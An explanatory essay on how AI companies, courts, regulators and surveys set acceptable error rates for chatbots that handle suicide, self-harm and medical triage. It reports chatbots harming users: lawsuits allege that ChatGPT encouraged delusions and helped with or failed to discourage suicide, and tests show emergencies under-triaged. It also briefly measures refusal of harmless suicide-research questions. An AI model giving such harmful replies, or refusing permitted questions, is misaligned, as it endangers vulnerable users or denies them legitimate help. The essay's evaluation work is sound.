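OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and react to what it writes. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last reply in a conversation, while the new ones grade every reply and report the share that doesn't violate the company's policies.

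Grading every reply can catch a dangerous answer in the middle of a conversation that ends well, but the share of acceptable replies can be high even when a conversation goes badly. If 49 of 50 replies are fine and the other one encourages self-harm, the model scores 98%. Across 100 conversations of that length, a score of 99% could mean one bad reply in each of 50 conversations, or a single conversation in which all 50 replies were bad.

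Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. OpenAI refers to "our safety bar" when describing its tests on challenging prompts, but it doesn't state what score would have been too low. It also runs those tests on the model without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, so the results aren't residual error rates.

OpenAI does publish numerical thresholds for biological weapons capability. For example, a model that scores above 31% on a test of virology troubleshooting crosses one of four indicative thresholds for "High" capability, a category that requires extra safeguards. OpenAI doesn't apply these thresholds mechanically. GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6% on that test but missed two of the four thresholds, and the company still treated it as High. The thresholds also concern what a model can do rather than how often it makes mistakes. But because they are published, outsiders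 can see them and ask why the company decided as it did.

On the mental health tests, GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their predecessors, with no statistically significant differences. Showing no significant decline from the previous model is a weak standard for a release. Suppose a company tests each new model on 1,000 replies, and compliance slips from 95% to 93.5%, then 92%, then 90.5%. None of the three drops is statistically significant if the replies are independent, but together they nearly double the failure rate. A fixed minimum would catch the decline, and so would comparing each model with the best earlier one instead of the latest. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards because the tests and graders change, so a slow decline is harder for outsiders to notice.

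### Anthropic's single-turn and multi-turn results

Anthropic reports single-turn tests, in which the model answers one message, separately from multi-turn tests, in which it responds over several messages. In results on suicide and self-harm that Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 to 97.2%. Scores were much lower in multi-turn conversations, at 86% for Opus 4.5 and 56% for Opus 4.1.

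Opus 4.1 might have seemed nearly as safe as its successor on single-turn scores alone. Length alone may not explain the drop in the multi-turn tests, because they used different scenarios and were harder, for example by requiring the model to ask clarifying questions. Still, a 97% threshold on single messages would have passed a model that handled almost half of the longer scenarios badly.

Anthropic also measured how often the models refused harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. For Opus 4.5 the rate was 0.075%, so its high score on single messages didn't come simply from refusing to discuss suicide.

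In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 respond to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It released the models after largely fixing these problems by changing the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) on claude.ai, its chat website. Other companies that build apps on these models write their own system prompts, so their users may not benefit from the fix.

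On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single-turn harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5, but contains no minimum score for mental health. Anthropic has since released newer models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

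### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of a model's safety training may degrade. The news report *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* repeats this admission alongside the October figures. People in distress are probably more likely than others to have long conversations, so the safeguards may fail those who need them most.

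With the October update, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It didn't specify whether this means 95% of replies or 95% of conversations. If it means replies, and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 92% chance of containing at least one failure. Failures tend to cluster in a few users' conversations, so the real chance would be lower, but the two readings would still imply very different failure rates per conversation.

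Some of ChatGPT's safeguards also initially looked at one message at a time. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system could switch temporarily to a more careful model when a conversation turned to a sensitive subject, and that it did this "on a per-message basis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A request for help with a letter to a sister seems ordinary by itself, but it can mean something else if the user spent the previous evening describing how hopeless they felt.

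In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognize risks that only become clear over time, which the company calls a difficult, long-term challenge. It found that the summaries made no meaningful difference to users' preferences in everyday chats. OpenAI also reports that Astra made significant gains on conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. It tested these conversations with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several chats.

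### The flags on one account

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

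OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. In its court filing, the company said ChatGPT had done so more than 100 times.

Both accounts could be accurate. A chatbot can refer someone to a crisis line 100 times and still give several replies that make things worse. Its record might look good when counted per response, even if one of its users was a boy who showed more signs of danger every month. If the parents' figures are right, the company's software detected the risk repeatedly, and the failure was mainly in what happened afterwards, which no test of individual replies would measure.

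A company could set a threshold for each user instead, for example by having a person review any account with more than ten high-confidence flags in a week. If a reviewer can handle 250 accounts a week, reviewing all 1.8 million users in the earlier illustration would take 7,200 reviewers, while reviewing the 1% with the most worrying patterns would take 72. People who want privacy might also stop talking about suicidal thoughts if they expect a stranger to read the conversation, and some of them may have nobody else to tell.

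### What the states are suing over

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. Their complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

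These cases could influence the error rate without setting a numerical limit. If they turn mainly on whether OpenAI misled people about safety, the outcome depends partly on what it promised. A company could reduce the risk of being found to have misled people by making fewer mistakes or by making more modest claims. A settlement could go further and require regular tests or outside monitoring, and the states would then have to decide which results are good enough.

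### California counts referrals

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. The law defines these as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes customer service bots, among others. It is debatable whether the definition covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which many people use for company.

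An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk with users unless it has a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

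From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The law doesn't require them to report how often the chatbot missed a person in danger or gave a harmful reply.

The number of referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations needed one. Suppose two companies each report 100,000 referrals, all in conversations that needed one. If the first company had 110,000 such conversations and the second had a million, the first missed 10,000 and the second missed 900,000. An increase from one year to the next could mean that more users were in distress, that the company had become better at noticing them, or that the chatbot had started giving a crisis number to users who didn't need it, such as people discussing a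 sad film.

People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But the law requires operators to maintain a protocol, so a single dangerous reply probably doesn't violate it if the operator had a suitable protocol and followed it. California therefore requires certain safeguards but lets companies decide what failure rate is acceptable.

### Whether companies should set the rate themselves

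Companies can act much faster than regulators. On 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), a plan for 120 days of safety changes. A month later, it released an updated model with a failure rate of 7% on the psychosis test, down from 73%. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI came out in August 2026 and proposed no limit. A legal maximum based on the August 2025 model's failure rate would have been far too lenient by October.

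Chatbot companies also have data that nobody else has. If one message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thoughts, an outside researcher would need about two million randomly chosen messages to find 1,000 examples. OpenAI can search its own traffic, notice a new kind of failure and check whether a change fixed it. A regulator writing a test without this information might focus on the wrong conversations. A badly designed limit could also do harm, since a company fined only for unsafe replies might make its chatbot give a phone number and end the conversation.

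The speed is less reassuring given that OpenAI had released the August model without a test for psychosis or mania, and that its 120-day plan followed a lawsuit over a death, though the company wrote in September that the work was already under way. Companies can also relax their safeguards quickly. Turley explained the switching system in response to strong reactions from users, some of whom disliked being moved to a different model. A person who depends emotionally on a chatbot is also a loyal customer, so the company may lose money by encouraging that person to rely on it less.

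Companies' access to conversation data is a good reason to give them a large role in measurement, but a much weaker reason to let them decide alone which result is acceptable. OpenAI defines the desired behaviour, selects the hard cases, chooses what to compare the model with and decides which figures to publish. Each choice may be sensible, but outsiders can't check whether other reasonable choices would have made the model look worse. If OpenAI's access to real conversations is the reason to trust its judgement, the company could publish the failure rate in those conversations, with a margin of error and a separate figure for the most dangerous replies. Independent clinicians could grade a random sample under a duty of confidentiality. Regulators or courts could then argue about whether the rate was low enough, which they can't do with a 65% reduction from an unknown starting point.

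## Test scores and real use of chatbots for health questions

More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI designs its own tests and decides which results are good enough, as it does for conversations about suicide. Most of these tests grade the chatbot's answers, but a good answer doesn't always lead to a good decision. In a study published by an Oxford team in February 2026, language models named a relevant medical condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the whole case, but people who used the same models named one less than 35% of the time.

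### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench is a public test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries to develop its 5,000 conversations, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging replies, and GPT-4.1 checked which ones each reply met. Its judgements matched those of doctors about as often as doctors' judgements matched each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

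Replies gain points for meeting some criteria and lose points for meeting others. In an invented example, the criteria for the man on warfarin might award 10 points for warning about bleeding, 5 for suggesting paracetamol and 5 for asking how long his back has hurt, and deduct 10 for recommending ibuprofen. A reply that gives the warning and suggests paracetamol but asks nothing is safe but incomplete, and gets 15 of 20 points, or 75%. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers are wrong, and converting it into a rate of unsafe responses requires looking at which criteria the model failed.

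An average score can also hide an occasional terrible answer. OpenAI therefore reported a second measure, worst-at-k, which is the expected score of the worst of k answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question four times and scores 70, 65, 60 and 25. Its average is 55. Its worst-at-2, the average of the lower score in every possible pair, is about 43, and its worst-at-4 is 25. A model that scored 55 every time would have the same average but a worst-at-4 of 55.

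TechRound reports that OpenAI used up to 16 answers per question, and that the worst score could be a third lower than the average. A model that averaged 60 could have a worst-at-16 score, the score for the worst of 16 answers, of about 40. Most people ask a question once and won't get the worst answer, but if 16 people ask the same question, one of them will. Worst-at-k, where k is the number of answers, would be a sensible basis for an acceptance threshold because unreliable models score lower on it. Somebody would still have to choose k, since the score falls as k rises, and check whether the worst answers are dangerous or merely incomplete.

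### HealthBench results in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published these scores, out of 100, in the system card for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

They are all averages. The card's health section gives no worst-at-k score and no minimum that a model has to reach.

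OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score dropped from 68.2 to 64.7. On the original HealthBench, Astra's score without the adjustment was 56.9, below the 59.8 that OpenAI reported for its o3 model in 2025. Astra may have scored lower only because it writes shorter answers.

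OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between models are mostly noise. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were trying to make the models fail, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

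OpenAI also ran its competitors' models on this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It lists Astra's score as 63.4, which OpenAI later corrected to 64.7 in the system card because it had misconfigured the test. The 1.3-point correction is almost a third of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, so small differences between models probably mean little.

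HealthBench Consensus may be the most useful version for setting a threshold, because it includes only criteria that at least two physicians validated. Scores on it have stayed at about 95.5 across these three models, while scores on HealthBench Professional rose by 13 points. The remaining failures could be hard to fix, or the grader could be wrong about them. OpenAI could find out which by having doctors read the answers that lost points, and a company that wanted to limit such failures to 1% would have to do this first.

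### What people did with the chatbots' advice

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, three models from 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. The researchers randomly assigned almost 1,300 people in the UK to use either one of the models or any other method they liked, and most people in the second group used a search engine. The participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as seeing a general practitioner or going to hospital.

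Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time and the right next step about 56% of the time. People who used the models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time and the right next step about 44% of the time. People without a chatbot named a relevant condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than chatbot users. Chatbot users were also no better than people without a chatbot at choosing the next step, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

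University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three reasons for the gap. People didn't know which details to give the model, small differences in wording changed its answers, and many replies mixed good advice with bad. For example, two participants described symptoms of the same condition, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

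If a regulator had allowed these models to miss the condition in up to 6% of cases and had tested them without users, the three would have met that limit on average. Yet about two-thirds of the people using them failed to name a relevant condition. The gap between the models alone and people using them was much smaller for deciding what to do next. That decision matters more for safety, because a patient who goes to hospital can get treatment without knowing what is wrong. The models alone got it wrong in 44% of cases, so even perfect communication with users wouldn't have made them safe.

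The participants were not ill, and someone who really has the worst headache of their life might describe it more vividly, or call an ambulance without asking a chatbot. The models tested are also about two years old. According to OpenAI, physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, was less likely than older models to answer without asking for missing context, which should help with the first of the three problems. But those physicians were reading replies, and only another study with users can show how much the gap has narrowed.

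### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 scenarios from 21 medical specialties, and three physicians determined the right level of urgency for each. They ran every scenario in 16 versions, which produced 960 answers. The versions varied details such as the patient's race, whether somebody played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had insurance.

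ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In an asthma scenario, it recognized early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes.

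Mount Sinai also reports that about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health every day. That number is probably for ChatGPT as a whole, since OpenAI first offered ChatGPT Health to a small group of users, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*.

The 52% comes from only 64 of the 960 answers. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the released data and found that only four of the 60 scenarios, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis, had the emergency department as their single correct answer. Each scenario had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 resulting answers were not urgent enough. These included 28 of the 32 asthma answers but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis answers, so the 52% mostly reflects asthma.

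The original test also made the tool choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of each scenario, in four formats, to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

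| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter only | 21% |

A limit of 25% would pass these models in two of the formats and fail them in the other two. When cases were in the patient's wording, graders assigned every failed free-text answer the letter C, meaning a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers recommended more urgent care than that. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or they couldn't measure them. The graders had to reduce this plan to one letter. A physician who reviewed two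 of the answers to these hardest cases considered both safe.

Forcing a model to pick a letter can also make it look worse. In an asthma case that a language model wrote for the researchers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

These results weaken the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but they don't show that the product is safe. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. All six models usually told the asthma patient without test results to see a doctor within a day or two, whatever the format. The reviewing physician thought this was defensible for someone who could still speak in full sentences, while the Mount Sinai physicians had called the case an emergency. Doctors have to agree on which cases are emergencies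 before anyone can set a maximum rate of missed emergencies.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also argue that the test stopped too early. In free text, 60% of answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. The researchers expect the advice to improve once the patient replies. In the Oxford study, however, much of the useful information got lost in conversation. Newer models may be better at asking, but patients still have to understand the question and answer it correctly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted patient replies, which would show whether a model uses the information it asks for, though not whether real patients would supply it.

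In its June account of its health work, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognizing when someone may need urgent care, but it doesn't discuss the Mount Sinai test.

### NOHARM and the advice that models leave out

Triage tests check one decision, but a patient often needs several things at once, such as a drug, a blood test and a follow-up appointment. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often models get such plans dangerously wrong. They used 100 cases based on questions Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. The researchers expanded the study in 2026 to include models up to GPT-5.5.

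Following the models' advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. The best results came from clinical tools that search medical references before answering. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For example, a model might give sensible advice about a patient's dizziness but not suggest the electrocardiogram that would reveal a dangerous heart rhythm.

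The true rate of dangerous advice may be lower than these figures. The automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle without being told. But all the models did worse when the researchers added details that shouldn't have changed the advice, and real patients often include such details.

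Wu and colleagues also calculated that doing nothing would carry the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model had a lower rate, so even the worst might be an improvement on no care. A rate of 24.6% would still be alarming compared with a specialist's advice.

The researchers then ran a randomized study with 101 American doctors, who each wrote plans for six cases. The doctors used ordinary references for two cases, could consult GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. They wrote better plans with access to AI, which is more encouraging than the Oxford result. But doctors who used AI still scored below the leading models alone, and they often left out good recommendations GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model alone. So even trained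 users lose some of the benefit of a good answer, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure that loss.

### Thresholds and disclaimers for health features

At launch, OpenAI said ChatGPT Health was designed to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Stating such a purpose helps keep a product outside medical device law, but people still ask questions such as whether their chest pain can wait until morning. OpenAI also promotes ChatGPT's ability to explain lab results and recognize when a user may need urgent care.

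The company's June account gives no minimum score for offering these features, but it compares ChatGPT with doctors, much as the FDA later suggested for medical devices. Physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared them with the models' replies. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher and found that it missed fewer warning signs than the physicians did. The comparison is good evidence about the quality of the text, but it leaves out what doctors can do in a clinic, such as examining the patient and noticing when someone hasn't understood them.

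OpenAI also monitors real conversations, and reports that the share of health responses with at least one possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the rate before or after this drop, just as it doesn't for its 65% reduction in non-compliant replies about suicide. A monitor for factual errors would probably also miss most omissions, which were the main source of severe errors in NOHARM.

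Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, wants AI systems tested with real users, as new drugs are in clinical trials. OpenAI could afford to do this before major releases. It would need about 1,100 participants in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 44% to 50% in the share of people who choose the right next step. Detecting a drop in dangerous decisions from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 in each group. Participants could work through invented cases online, as they did in the Oxford study, so nobody would risk their health. The comparison group could use the previous model or a search engine. Before the trial began, the company could publish the result it required.

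## What doctors and the public say they would accept

Before a trial, a company that announces the result it requires could choose that result by asking the people who will use the product or depend on it. In a 2025 Swedish survey, doctors and the public both wanted AI to make fewer mistakes than the health workers now doing the same job. For patients with chest pain, doctors would accept an AI missing 5 emergencies in 100, while the public would accept none.

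### Chest pain in the Swedish survey

*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), by Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, reports on a questionnaire mailed to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults across Sweden. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) responded. The questionnaire described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain by urgency, doing the same for sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. It also gave the accuracy of human staff at each task. Respondents then wrote down the largest number of cases they would let an AI miss or refer unnecessarily.

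| Chest pain | Nurse now | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 100 emergencies | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Referred needlessly, out of 100 other patients | 66 | 50 | 50 |

In the other two tasks, both groups again demanded more accuracy from the AI than from people.

The public's limit of zero is probably a median, because the mean could be zero only if every respondent wrote zero. The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* reports only that "many" members of the public wanted no missed cases. No trial could prove that an AI meets a limit of zero. By the rule of three, an AI that caught 300 emergencies in a row could still be missing 1% of them.

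Respondents could ask for fewer mistakes of both kinds, but developers often have to accept more of one kind to reduce the other. A British article, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cites studies in which AI tuned to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. If chest pain triage tools performed similarly, some would meet the Swedish limit of 50 needless referrals in 100 and others would not.

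Researchers could learn more by asking people to choose between AIs with different error rates. One might miss 5 of 100 emergencies and needlessly refer 30 of 100 other patients, while another might miss 1 and needlessly refer 80. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) used a choice-based survey of this type to study how people in Denmark weigh an AI's performance against its ability to explain itself.

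Both Swedish limits are far stricter than what chatbots have achieved in tests. Even in the most favourable format of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' small test, the models under-triaged 17% of emergencies. Only about one in ten of the Swedish public had used AI for health advice. Lund (2026), in *More and more people are turning to Dr AI for advice*, cites a separate report with a similar result, which found that four in ten Swedes use a public AI tool and one in five of those have asked it about their health. People who use chatbots regularly might set a different limit.

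### Whether people hold AI to a higher standard

In February 2022 a hospital in Copenhagen began using an AI to diagnose osteoarthritis, a wearing down of the joints, from knee X-rays. It misclassified the first patient. The team running it then asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept in this task, first from people and then from AI. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 staff members, including secretaries, accepted an average of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. The researchers excluded a 45th respondent, who accepted 30% from people and 80% from AI, as an outlier. Including that answer would have raised the AI average to 8.4%.

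In earlier research, human readers made errors in 10% to 14% of such cases, and this AI made errors in 13%. The error rate staff would accept from people was therefore close to the human rate, while the rate they would accept from AI was about half of this AI's rate.

A much larger German survey found that people didn't consistently accept fewer errors from algorithms than from human experts. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, questioned 3,086 people about predictions of loan defaults, repeat offences, suitability for a job and healthy behaviour. Respondents thought algorithms got about one in four decisions wrong, and would accept error rates 14 to 21 percentage points lower than their own estimates.

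The way the researchers asked may explain part of the difference. Except on loans, each German respondent answered questions about either algorithms or experts. The Danish staff answered questions about both, one right after the other, which invites a comparison. Their department had also just seen the AI fail. The Swedish survey doesn't show whether respondents would hold AI and nurses to different limits, because they learned how often the nurse missed an emergency but set a limit only for the AI. Physicians who would let an AI miss 5 in 100 might set the same limit for a nurse.

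Clinicians also tolerate mistakes in ordinary tests. In *Unmet needs in cellulitis diagnosis*, 18 of 25 health professionals said they would accept a test for this skin infection that missed one case in ten. Some reasoned that no test is perfect and that they would use their own judgement as well. Four found that rate unacceptable, largely because colleagues might stop trusting the test and prescribe antibiotics anyway. An untreated heart attack is usually more dangerous than an untreated skin infection, so the stricter Swedish limit doesn't necessarily reflect distrust of AI.

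Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of radiologists who missed a cancer than of an AI that did, mostly because they saw human error as understandable. Two of them gave a stronger reason, which was that an AI can repeat the same mistake wherever hospitals use it, while a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day harms a limited number of women.

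### Calculating a threshold from how often people follow advice

All of these surveys concern the AI's own mistakes, but a mistake usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, calculates how accurate an AI must be if nurses follow some of its wrong advice. The model has three inputs: the AI's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. It uses them to predict reliance, the share of recommendations that the nurse follows. If A is the AI's accuracy, the nurse's predicted error rate is

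error rate = reliance × (1 − A).

A new nurse with a complex task follows a share of the AI's recommendations equal to 0.671 + 0.301A, where A is the AI's accuracy. At 89.4% accuracy, the nurse follows about 94% of recommendations and 10.6% of recommendations are wrong, so the nurse's error rate is 0.94 × 0.106, or just under 10%. The AI therefore needs an accuracy of at least 89.4% to keep errors below 10%. The table gives the required accuracy for several limits.

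| Limit on the nurse's error rate | New nurse, complex task | Ten years' experience, simple task |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 89.4% | 80.6% |
| 20% | 77.9% | 53.9% |

The threshold for new nurses depends very little on how they behave. If they followed every recommendation, the AI would need an accuracy of 90% instead of 89.4%. The gap between the two columns comes mostly from assumptions, because Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity on theoretical grounds rather than estimating them from data.

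The basic model also assumes that nurses are always right when they reject the AI's advice, an assumption Tajima relaxes in a second version. Experienced nurses with simple tasks would reject about 43% of recommendations even from a perfect AI. If their own judgement were right only 70% of the time, they would still make errors in about 13% of cases, so no improvement in the AI could bring the error rate below 10%. But nurses who often caught wrong advice could safely use a much less accurate AI.

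Tajima estimated the effect of accuracy from three experiments that included no nurses. In them, 3,502 online workers used an algorithm to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. A nurse who could lose a licence over a wrong dose may check advice more carefully, or may follow it more often at the end of a night shift. Tajima calls the model's thresholds "illustrative model outputs, not nursing-derived empirical standards" and wants researchers to test the model with nurses before anyone relies on it.

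Tajima puts the accuracy of current language models on complex clinical tasks at 50% to 70%, based on research from 2024. Newer systems do better. The Next Web reports that one, Mira, correctly diagnosed about 87% of more than 500 emergency cases, compared with 78% for a panel of six doctors, though the patients were simulated and the information was clean text. At 87% accuracy, Tajima's formula gives an error rate of about 12% for a new nurse with a complex task, so Mira would fail a 10% limit. But the doctors were wrong in 22% of the cases, and a hospital might reasonably ask why it should reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than they do. The formula can't be used to settle this, because the user has to supply the limit.

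### Equal to a clinician, better than one, or better than nothing

The FDA's idea of a "median clinician" is one version of the view that an AI should be at least as good as the person it replaces. The argument is that patients then lose nothing. The British article on chest X-rays applies this view to AI that reports on them without a radiologist. Specialists in capsule endoscopy, in which patients swallow a small camera, apply it to false alarms. *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* gives their minimum requirement as a false-alarm rate not significantly above that of expert readers.

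A breast screening example in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* shows how to make this comparison. An AI ruled out cancer in 85,220 mammograms, including 223 from women who did have cancer. Radiologists had missed 82 of the same cancers, so replacing the radiologists with the AI would have meant 141 additional missed cancers. The AI had also kept for review 66 cancers that radiologists had overlooked. If radiologists found half of those on a closer look, the net increase would be 108 missed cancers. The AI is still worse than the radiologists at this setting, but counting all 223 misses against it would make the gap look about twice as large.

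An AI could miss as many cancers as radiologists do but harm different women, for example by missing 100 cancers that radiologists would have found and finding 100 that they would have missed. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people would tolerate this. People might if the women at risk were a random group, but probably not if they were mostly women with dense breasts or women from one ethnic minority.

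Repeated mistakes are the best argument for demanding that AI be better than clinicians. A higher standard also pushes companies to keep improving, and it is realistic for some tasks. Medical Economics (2025) describes a study of 461 online urgent-care visits in which an AI and the physician fully agreed 57% of the time. When they differed, reviewers more often preferred the AI's recommendations. However, the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the AI's maker had funded the study.

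But a higher standard can also lead to more deaths. If an AI caught 90 of 100 chest pain emergencies, both Swedish groups would reject it, and the hospital would keep the nurse, who catches 84. Six more people would then go home with a serious condition than if the hospital had used the AI. The standard would protect patients only if it led the company to improve the AI quickly, or if the AI's mistakes were more dangerous than the nurse's. A hospital could instead let the AI check the nurse's decisions until it was good enough to replace the nurse.

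An AI could also be acceptable because it is better than the care a person would otherwise get. In its introduction, *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* argues that even modest accuracy can add value by saving work and expanding access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues think that AI need not make fewer errors than people if it helps departments that are short of staff. *Why we should not mistake accuracy of medical AI for efficiency* argues that AI does not always save work, because staff need new skills and somebody has to maintain the systems. A hospital that accepts more errors in exchange for saved time should therefore measure the time saved as well as the errors.

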